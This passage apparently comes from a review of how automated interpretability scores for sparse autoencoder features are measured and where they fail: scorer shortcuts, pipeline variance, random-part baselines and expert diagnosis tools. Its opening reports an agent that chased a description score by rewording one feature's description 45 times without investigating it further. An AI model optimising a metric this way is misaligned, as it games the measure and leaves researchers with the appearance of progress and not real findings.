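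Because the agent was optimising for this metric, it made 45 attempts to reword one feature's description, for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely amplified features, because the metric didn't measure what it could learn that way. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

### Scores without reading the description

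A scorer could do well without using the description if the test passages contain clues to the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marked tokens is such a clue in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks only tokens above 30% of the passage's highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number based on a looser count, an average of 3.6 tokens.

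Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and answers "no" when the count equals that fixed number. On 500 features of GPT-2 Small, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative passages) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. This rule requires the fixed number in advance. A version that used only the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but its results on a small set of Gemma features were inconclusive.

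The current version of Delphi has a different clue, because it always marks the same position in passages that don't activate the feature. A rule that checks only this position scores 0.978.

There is little sign that language models exploit these clues. Chen found that neither of the two scorers followed the number of marks. When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer descriptions of the wrong features, its fuzzing accuracy was 0.51, so it must have been relying on the descriptions. Chen did not show that any published ranking of SAEs is wrong. But an accuracy of 0.84 is unimpressive if a rule that ignores the description gets 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the accuracy of the best such rule next to each score, and checking that the score falls sharply when the descriptions are shuffled. Even with these checks, scores vary with the explainer, the corpus and the wording of the prompts, and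 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices like these.

### Good descriptions of unreliable features

A description can fit every text on which a feature fires and still mislead, because the feature may not fire on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The prompt did not include a description, so a bad description could not cause a low result.

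They applied this to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call these "many" interpretable features, but 82 is about 6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne incorrectly cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

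To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so most of the failures were due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, as when the feature for words starting with S did not fire on "short". Low sensitivity, like absorption, gets worse in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The true averages may be higher or lower, because the test left out 79% of the features in the largest SAE. Some fired too rarely, and others did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

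### Functions with known definitions

None of these tests can establish whether a description is correct, because nobody knows the true definition of a learned feature. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing explainers on more than 2,000 hand-written functions, whose definitions are known. Here the hand-written functions are used to evaluate the explainer instead of the SAE.

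The functions resemble things researchers have found in neural networks. Some do arithmetic, some change strings of letters, some respond to a concept such as road transport, and some return facts. Many have a complication, such as returning the capital of any country except those in South America. The explainer can't see the code, so it chooses inputs, looks at the outputs, and writes a description or a program of its own.

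For functions on numbers, a program passes if its squared error is less than a tenth of the function's own average square. For functions on strings, it must give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. Descriptions in words get an easier test, in which another language model uses the description to pick the function's real behaviour out of three options. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4, working as an agent, had these success rates:

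| Functions | What GPT-4 wrote | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Program | 33% |
| Strings | Program | 23% |
| Strings | Description | 82% |
| Concepts | Description | 56% |
| Facts | Description | 78% |

GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones would probably do much better. On the same string functions, the success rate was more than three times higher for descriptions than for programs. The wrong options in the description test came from other functions, so a rough idea of the rule was often enough to eliminate them. The same happens in detection when the negatives are random passages.

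The agent also chose its inputs poorly. It tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When it began with ten examples, including two related to the concept, its success rate on concepts rose from 56% to 89%.

FIND can't measure how well a method works on real features, which may be messier than any function people would write. Part of its answer key is also inexact, because a language model, Vicuna-13B, runs the functions for concepts and facts. On average, it scored related words 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08. Only the functions on numbers and strings have definitions that a program applies exactly.

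### When the model writes the program

If the explainer writes code instead of a description, no scorer has to interpret the explanation. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads, which assign weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Claude Sonnet 4 received a summary of a head's largest weights and wrote a Python program to predict them from the text alone. It was then given the program's best and worst results and revised the program once. The team kept whichever version did better on new text.

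The score compares the real weights A with the predicted weights P:

IoU = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

Suppose a token puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, while the program puts all the weight on the first token. The smaller of the two weights at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger add up to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total, or 9 cents each. Like hand-written feature functions, they are exact and can be inspected.

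However, the programs were often poor descriptions of the heads they were written for. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program written for a different head fitted better. In TinyLlama, choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection raised the average IoU from about 0.35 to 0.74. The collection worked more like a list of descriptors to search, as in Zhang's Othello study, than a set of individual explanations.

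Hayes and colleagues also replaced real heads with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing heads is a stronger test than matching weights, but many heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token and may do little. In TinyLlama, deleting the best-matched quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Replacement did less damage than deletion only for the heads after that quarter.

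### What people still have to check

Programs work for attention heads because position, spelling and grammar explain much of where a head attends. Properties of meaning are harder to capture in a program. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a compromise, a structured language for descriptions that combine exact tokens, forms of a word, categories of meaning and contexts. A program can check for an exact token, but checking whether a word belongs to a category of meaning still requires another method.

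The same limit appears when language models write yes/no properties for classifying texts. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten such properties, apply them to each text and then replace the least useful ones. For recognising emotions, the model replaced "Presence of exclamation marks" with a property about concrete threats or aggression. The new property was more useful for identifying anger, but a program cannot check it as it could the old one. Butler and colleagues note that any mistake the model makes in applying a property goes directly into the classifier's data. Their study concerns texts, not learned features, but a scorer's mistakes affect a feature's score in the same way.

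People still need to check a sample of the model's labels, including labels for texts that don't activate the feature. Some of those texts need to be hard to tell apart from ones that do, since random texts make broad descriptions look accurate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a blinded test in which people read a description and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature, and pick the one they expect to activate it.

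Exact code doesn't remove the need for judgement either. ChessGPT's "check" features matched an exact rule perfectly, but the match failed once someone thought to delete the plus sign that marks check in chess notation.

### Scoring without a description

Researchers who only want to know whether a feature is interpretable don't need to describe it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts a test called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature about equally strongly, and has to pick out the fifth, which doesn't activate it. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

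People found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the other four passages were among the strongest. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features in much the same order as people's did, with a correlation of 0.85, but were usually lower. This suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

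The human raters were the researchers themselves. The SAEs came from a language model with only 135 million parameters, so the agreement may not carry over to larger models. A version that takes less compute, which checks whether activating passages have similar embeddings, had a correlation of only 0.48 with human scores. Its score depends little on which token a feature fires on.

Intruder detection doesn't penalise a feature for having a description that is clumsy or hard to apply. But it can't show what the feature represents, or whether the feature activates on every case of a property researchers care about.

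## How far automated scores depend on the pipeline

Researchers use automated description scores to judge which sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs learn the most interpretable features, so a score should depend more on the SAE than on incidental choices, such as which texts the explainer reads. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measured four of these choices and concluded that together they affect scores more than the SAE's design does. Its data support this conclusion for the scores of single features, but much less clearly for the averages that researchers use to rank designs. SAEs with parts frozen at random values show that even a stable score can be poor evidence that an SAE has found anything meaningful.

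### Four changes to one pipeline

The team tested SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. In the basic setup, Google's Gemini Flash read the ten texts that activated a feature most strongly, out of 10,000 short texts from a mixed dataset called the Pile. It wrote a description and then scored it. The researchers changed one part of this setup at a time:

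| Part | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The same features on the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and program code |
| Draw | Five fresh draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, with a new description each time |
| Explainer | GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini Flash, with Gemini Flash still the scorer |
| Paraphrase | Three rewordings of each description, tested on the same texts |

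For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs with the rest of the pipeline fixed: a standard SAE, the nested Matryoshka design, and BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs.

The team used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. Purity is high if the feature fires most strongly on the texts that clearly express the concept.

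Changing the corpus can completely change a feature's description. With the Pile as the corpus, one Pythia feature was described as being about species of bacteria; with program code, it was described as being about computer viruses. Both descriptions scored well in simulation, at 0.87 and 0.79 respectively. The feature may respond to infection in a broad sense, which neither description captures.

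### Which features look interpretable

To measure how stable the scores were, the team used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score moves when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and the team treats values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

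| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, new texts changed the scores far more than new wording did. When the team ranked Pythia's features by detection score, the top tens for two paraphrases shared about nine features, while those for two draws of texts shared about one. Choosing the ten "most interpretable" features for further study would therefore give almost entirely different features after another draw.

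The texts can change a score even when the description stays the same. For one feature, three of the five draws produced the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

Low stability across corpora isn't always a fault, because a feature may really be easier to describe on some kinds of text. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and the web pages, which are similar, yet the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped no more than expected by chance.

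Much of the instability probably comes from the small size of the tests. Detection used ten activating texts and ten random ones, so one different answer moves the score by 0.05. A scorer that recognises three activating texts in ten on average and never accepts a random text would average 0.65, and chance alone would typically move its score by about 0.07. Within each draw, the typical spread between Pythia's features was only 0.05 to 0.06. The features may well differ in interpretability, but the test is too small to show it.

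More draws would help. If the errors in different draws are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n draws:

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

For detection, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. The formula cannot give a number of draws for simulation, because the ICC there is slightly negative. The paper describes simulation as predicting every token, but the prompt it prints calls for only one number per text. A correlation over a few texts can vary widely, which may partly explain simulation's low reliability.

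The fuzzing results may also reflect how the team ran the test. Average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, whereas Delphi's descriptions averaged 79% on fuzzing in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study. A test with scores this close to chance can't rank features consistently, so these results don't show that fuzzing is always unreliable.

### Do pipeline choices dominate?

The title's claim, that pipeline choices dominate the variance, rests on a calculation that divides the variance among the five sources. The SAE's design gets at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the other. The table compares these shares with a simpler measure for Pythia, the gap between the highest and lowest average score:

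| Source | Simulation: share | Simulation: gap | Detection: share | Detection: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 0.14 | 60% | 0.03 |
| Draw | 50% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Explainer | 5% | 0.01 | 11% | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 0.04 | 8% | 0.01 |
| SAE design | 2% | 0.15 | 1% | 0.02 |

SAE design and corpus change the average simulation score by about the same amount, yet corpus's share of the variation is 19 times as large. This is probably because the shares for pipeline choices such as corpus include changes in individual features' scores. The team could track the same features across corpora, but different SAEs have different features, so only their averages can be compared. The shares also leave out stable differences between features, although the published formula includes them, so the shares are not percentages of the total variation in scores.

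Researchers rank designs by their average scores, and random variation mostly cancels out over 250 features. The explainer and the wording affect these averages less than the design does for both scores in the table. The corpus affects them about as much as the design does for simulation and somewhat more for detection.

Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although with 239 features, random sampling should move the average by only about 0.02. The five draws also came out in the same order for both models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Something besides random sampling probably differed between the draws. If so, the large shares attributed to draws in simulation and purity are unreliable.

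The Apertus results raise a similar doubt about the comparison between SAE designs. On detection, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 and Matryoshka 0.62. This gap is about 0.7 times the typical spread between features, a medium to large effect, although the paper calls all the effects for this model small. But the same BatchTopK SAE, apparently with the same settings, scored 0.70 on detection in the paraphrase experiment and 0.62 in the explainer experiment. Its simulation scores in those experiments were 0.49 and 0.67, respectively. An unreported difference between runs could therefore have produced the whole gap between the designs. This supports the study's warning better than the variance shares do.

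The title's claim holds for single features, but the study doesn't establish it for rankings of SAE designs. Using the same texts and models for every SAE also avoids much of the problem. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. The team recommends repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer's version and a measure of stability. Its checklist omits the scorer and the prompts, which can also affect scores.

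### SAEs with random parts

Stable scores would still need a baseline to show how much of a score comes from what the SAE has learned. The random-weight copy of ChessGPT was the baseline for chess. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder determines when each feature fires and how strongly. The decoder gives each feature a direction, and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the model's activations. The team built three restricted versions:

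- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to. Training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a labelled concept. Editing is the RAVEL benchmark score for changing one fact without changing others.

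| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated descriptions, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, though the team ran this test only once.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matched trained SAEs on every measure. Their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing accuracy in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. At two of the three layers, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, barely more than an edit that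 does nothing can score, so similar editing scores at those layers are weak evidence that a baseline matches a trained SAE.

The two baselines with restricted decoders are also less random than they sound. Their encoders learn freely, so training determines when their features fire, which description scores depend on. The soft-frozen directions can also learn a good deal. The team calculates that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within the 0.8 limit of a given meaningful direction, but a partial match may be enough. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

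The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for description scores because it is the only one with random firing patterns. Its scores differ clearly from those of a trained SAE. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The experiment still shows that a high score is weak evidence by itself, since an SAE with severely restricted directions can get 0.88. The gap between a new SAE's scores and those of the baselines is more informative. The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

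### Repeatable and still wrong

Explained variance was the most repeatable measure in the study. For the fully trained BatchTopK SAE, it varied by only 0.001 across three seeds. But Korznikov's team found that it can be high even when an SAE has missed nearly all the features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. Four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance and recovered three of the 3,200 directions.

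Repeating a measurement reveals errors that vary between runs, but not errors that stay the same. For example, ChessGPT's plus-sign features would wrongly score as perfect detectors of check on every rerun with ordinary games. A high ICC therefore shows that a score is consistent, but the score may still not measure interpretability.

### Resampling the inputs

Yan and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the sample of inputs. They treat labelling as choosing the best match from a fixed list of concepts, and repeat the choice on altered versions of the dataset:

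1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Choose the best concept for the neuron on this dataset.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times, and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

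In an invented example, "bird" wins 62 times, "feather" 25, "wing" 9 and "sky" 4. The set is "bird", "feather" and "wing", which together have 96 of the 100 wins and show uncertainty that a single label would have hidden.

The method guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept were outside the set in this example, it could have won at most four times. Even if each run had only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability of four or fewer wins would be 2.4%. The guarantee is stronger when each run is more reliable.

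The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list and matches the neuron better than every other concept by a clear margin. A list with no suitable concept can produce a stable set of wrong answers, much as Zhang's Othello descriptors could miss what a feature represents. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all resample one dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, every run will share its bias.

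Yan's team applied the method to an image-recognition network with two labelling methods. NetDissect uses images in which people have marked concepts, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model that links images and text. NetDissect's labels were more stable and more concrete. CLIP-Dissect sometimes found concepts that NetDissect missed, but it also gave labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

Applying this to written descriptions would be harder, because there is no fixed list and two explainers may word the same idea differently. It would also be expensive. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, describing and scoring 1.5 million features 100 times with Llama would cost about $2 million.

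### Is the feature or the description at fault?

A low score can mean that the description is bad, which calls for a better explainer, or that the feature has no clear meaning, which calls for a better SAE. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people tell these cases apart and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B.

For each feature, three language models write descriptions, and the tool groups the phrases on which they agree. It displays these next to the activating texts and three scores for each description. An expert first compares pairs of similar features, then judges whether the descriptions fit the texts, and finally looks for the cause of any failure. A classifier learns from the expert's choices and labels the remaining features. Three experts each used the tool for about two hours:

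| Category | What is at fault | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation: the texts have no common pattern | Feature | 43–46% |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | Feature | 0.1–0.3% |
| Missed syntax: the descriptions omit a pattern in spelling or word form | Description | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context: the descriptions omit a topic or tone | Description | 1.5–4.5% |

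One pair of features shows why comparing similar features comes first. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and the other fired only on "state". The descriptions were accurate, so testing each feature separately would have found nothing wrong.

To check the labels, one of the researchers and a language model relabelled 233 features without seeing the experts' choices. Sorting features by score alone put 58% of the noisy ones in the "well explained" category, while the experts correctly identified 67–87% of them.

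The labels are less reliable for other categories and for features that no expert inspected. On the 233 features, the experts' labels averaged an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories. The classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29, although these features were probably harder than most. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features, so the classifier produced almost all the labels behind the percentages. The experts' totals for missed syntax ranged from 70 to 1,187.

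Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, and all three experts' results support this. But "noisy" may be too broad a category. It can include features with several meanings, and features that make sense only through their effect on the model's output, such as the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found. Retraining the SAE would be the wrong response to such a feature.

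### Two kinds of irreproducibility

Hand-written functions and model-written descriptions are difficult to reproduce for different reasons:

| What changes | Hand-written function | Model-written description |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The score is identical | The score may vary, because the model's answers can |
| The author | Another person may choose a different rule | Another explainer may write a different description |
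| The wording | No effect if the program returns the same labels | A small effect on detection and a large one on fuzzing |
| The texts | The score changes, but a program can label many texts cheaply | The score changes, and every extra text adds to the cost |
| Time | The code gives the same labels on saved data | The provider may update or withdraw the model |

Hand-written functions can differ greatly from author to author, as with the two ways of labelling Othello discs, but anyone can rerun them and see exactly which cases they treat differently. When two language models disagree, researchers can compare their descriptions, but it is harder to find out why a scorer accepted one text and rejected another.

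Most of the variance that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured comes from corpus and draw, which together account for at least 85% of it in simulation and purity, and for 80% and 63% in detection. This variance isn't specific to language models, since different texts would also change the score of a hand-written function. However, the study probably understates the part that comes from the models, because it used one scorer throughout and compared only two explainers. Its only test of a different prompt, which limited each description to ten words, lowered simulation scores on Apertus but hardly changed them on Pythia.

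The study also can't show how much a new version of the same model would change the scores. It names its scorer only as "Gemini Flash", a name Google has used for several successive models, so repeating the study exactly would be difficult. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and publishing the exact version, settings and prompts. They can also save every description and every answer from the scorer. The saved answers would give the same score each time, like a hand-written function, but researchers would need the original model to label a new text.
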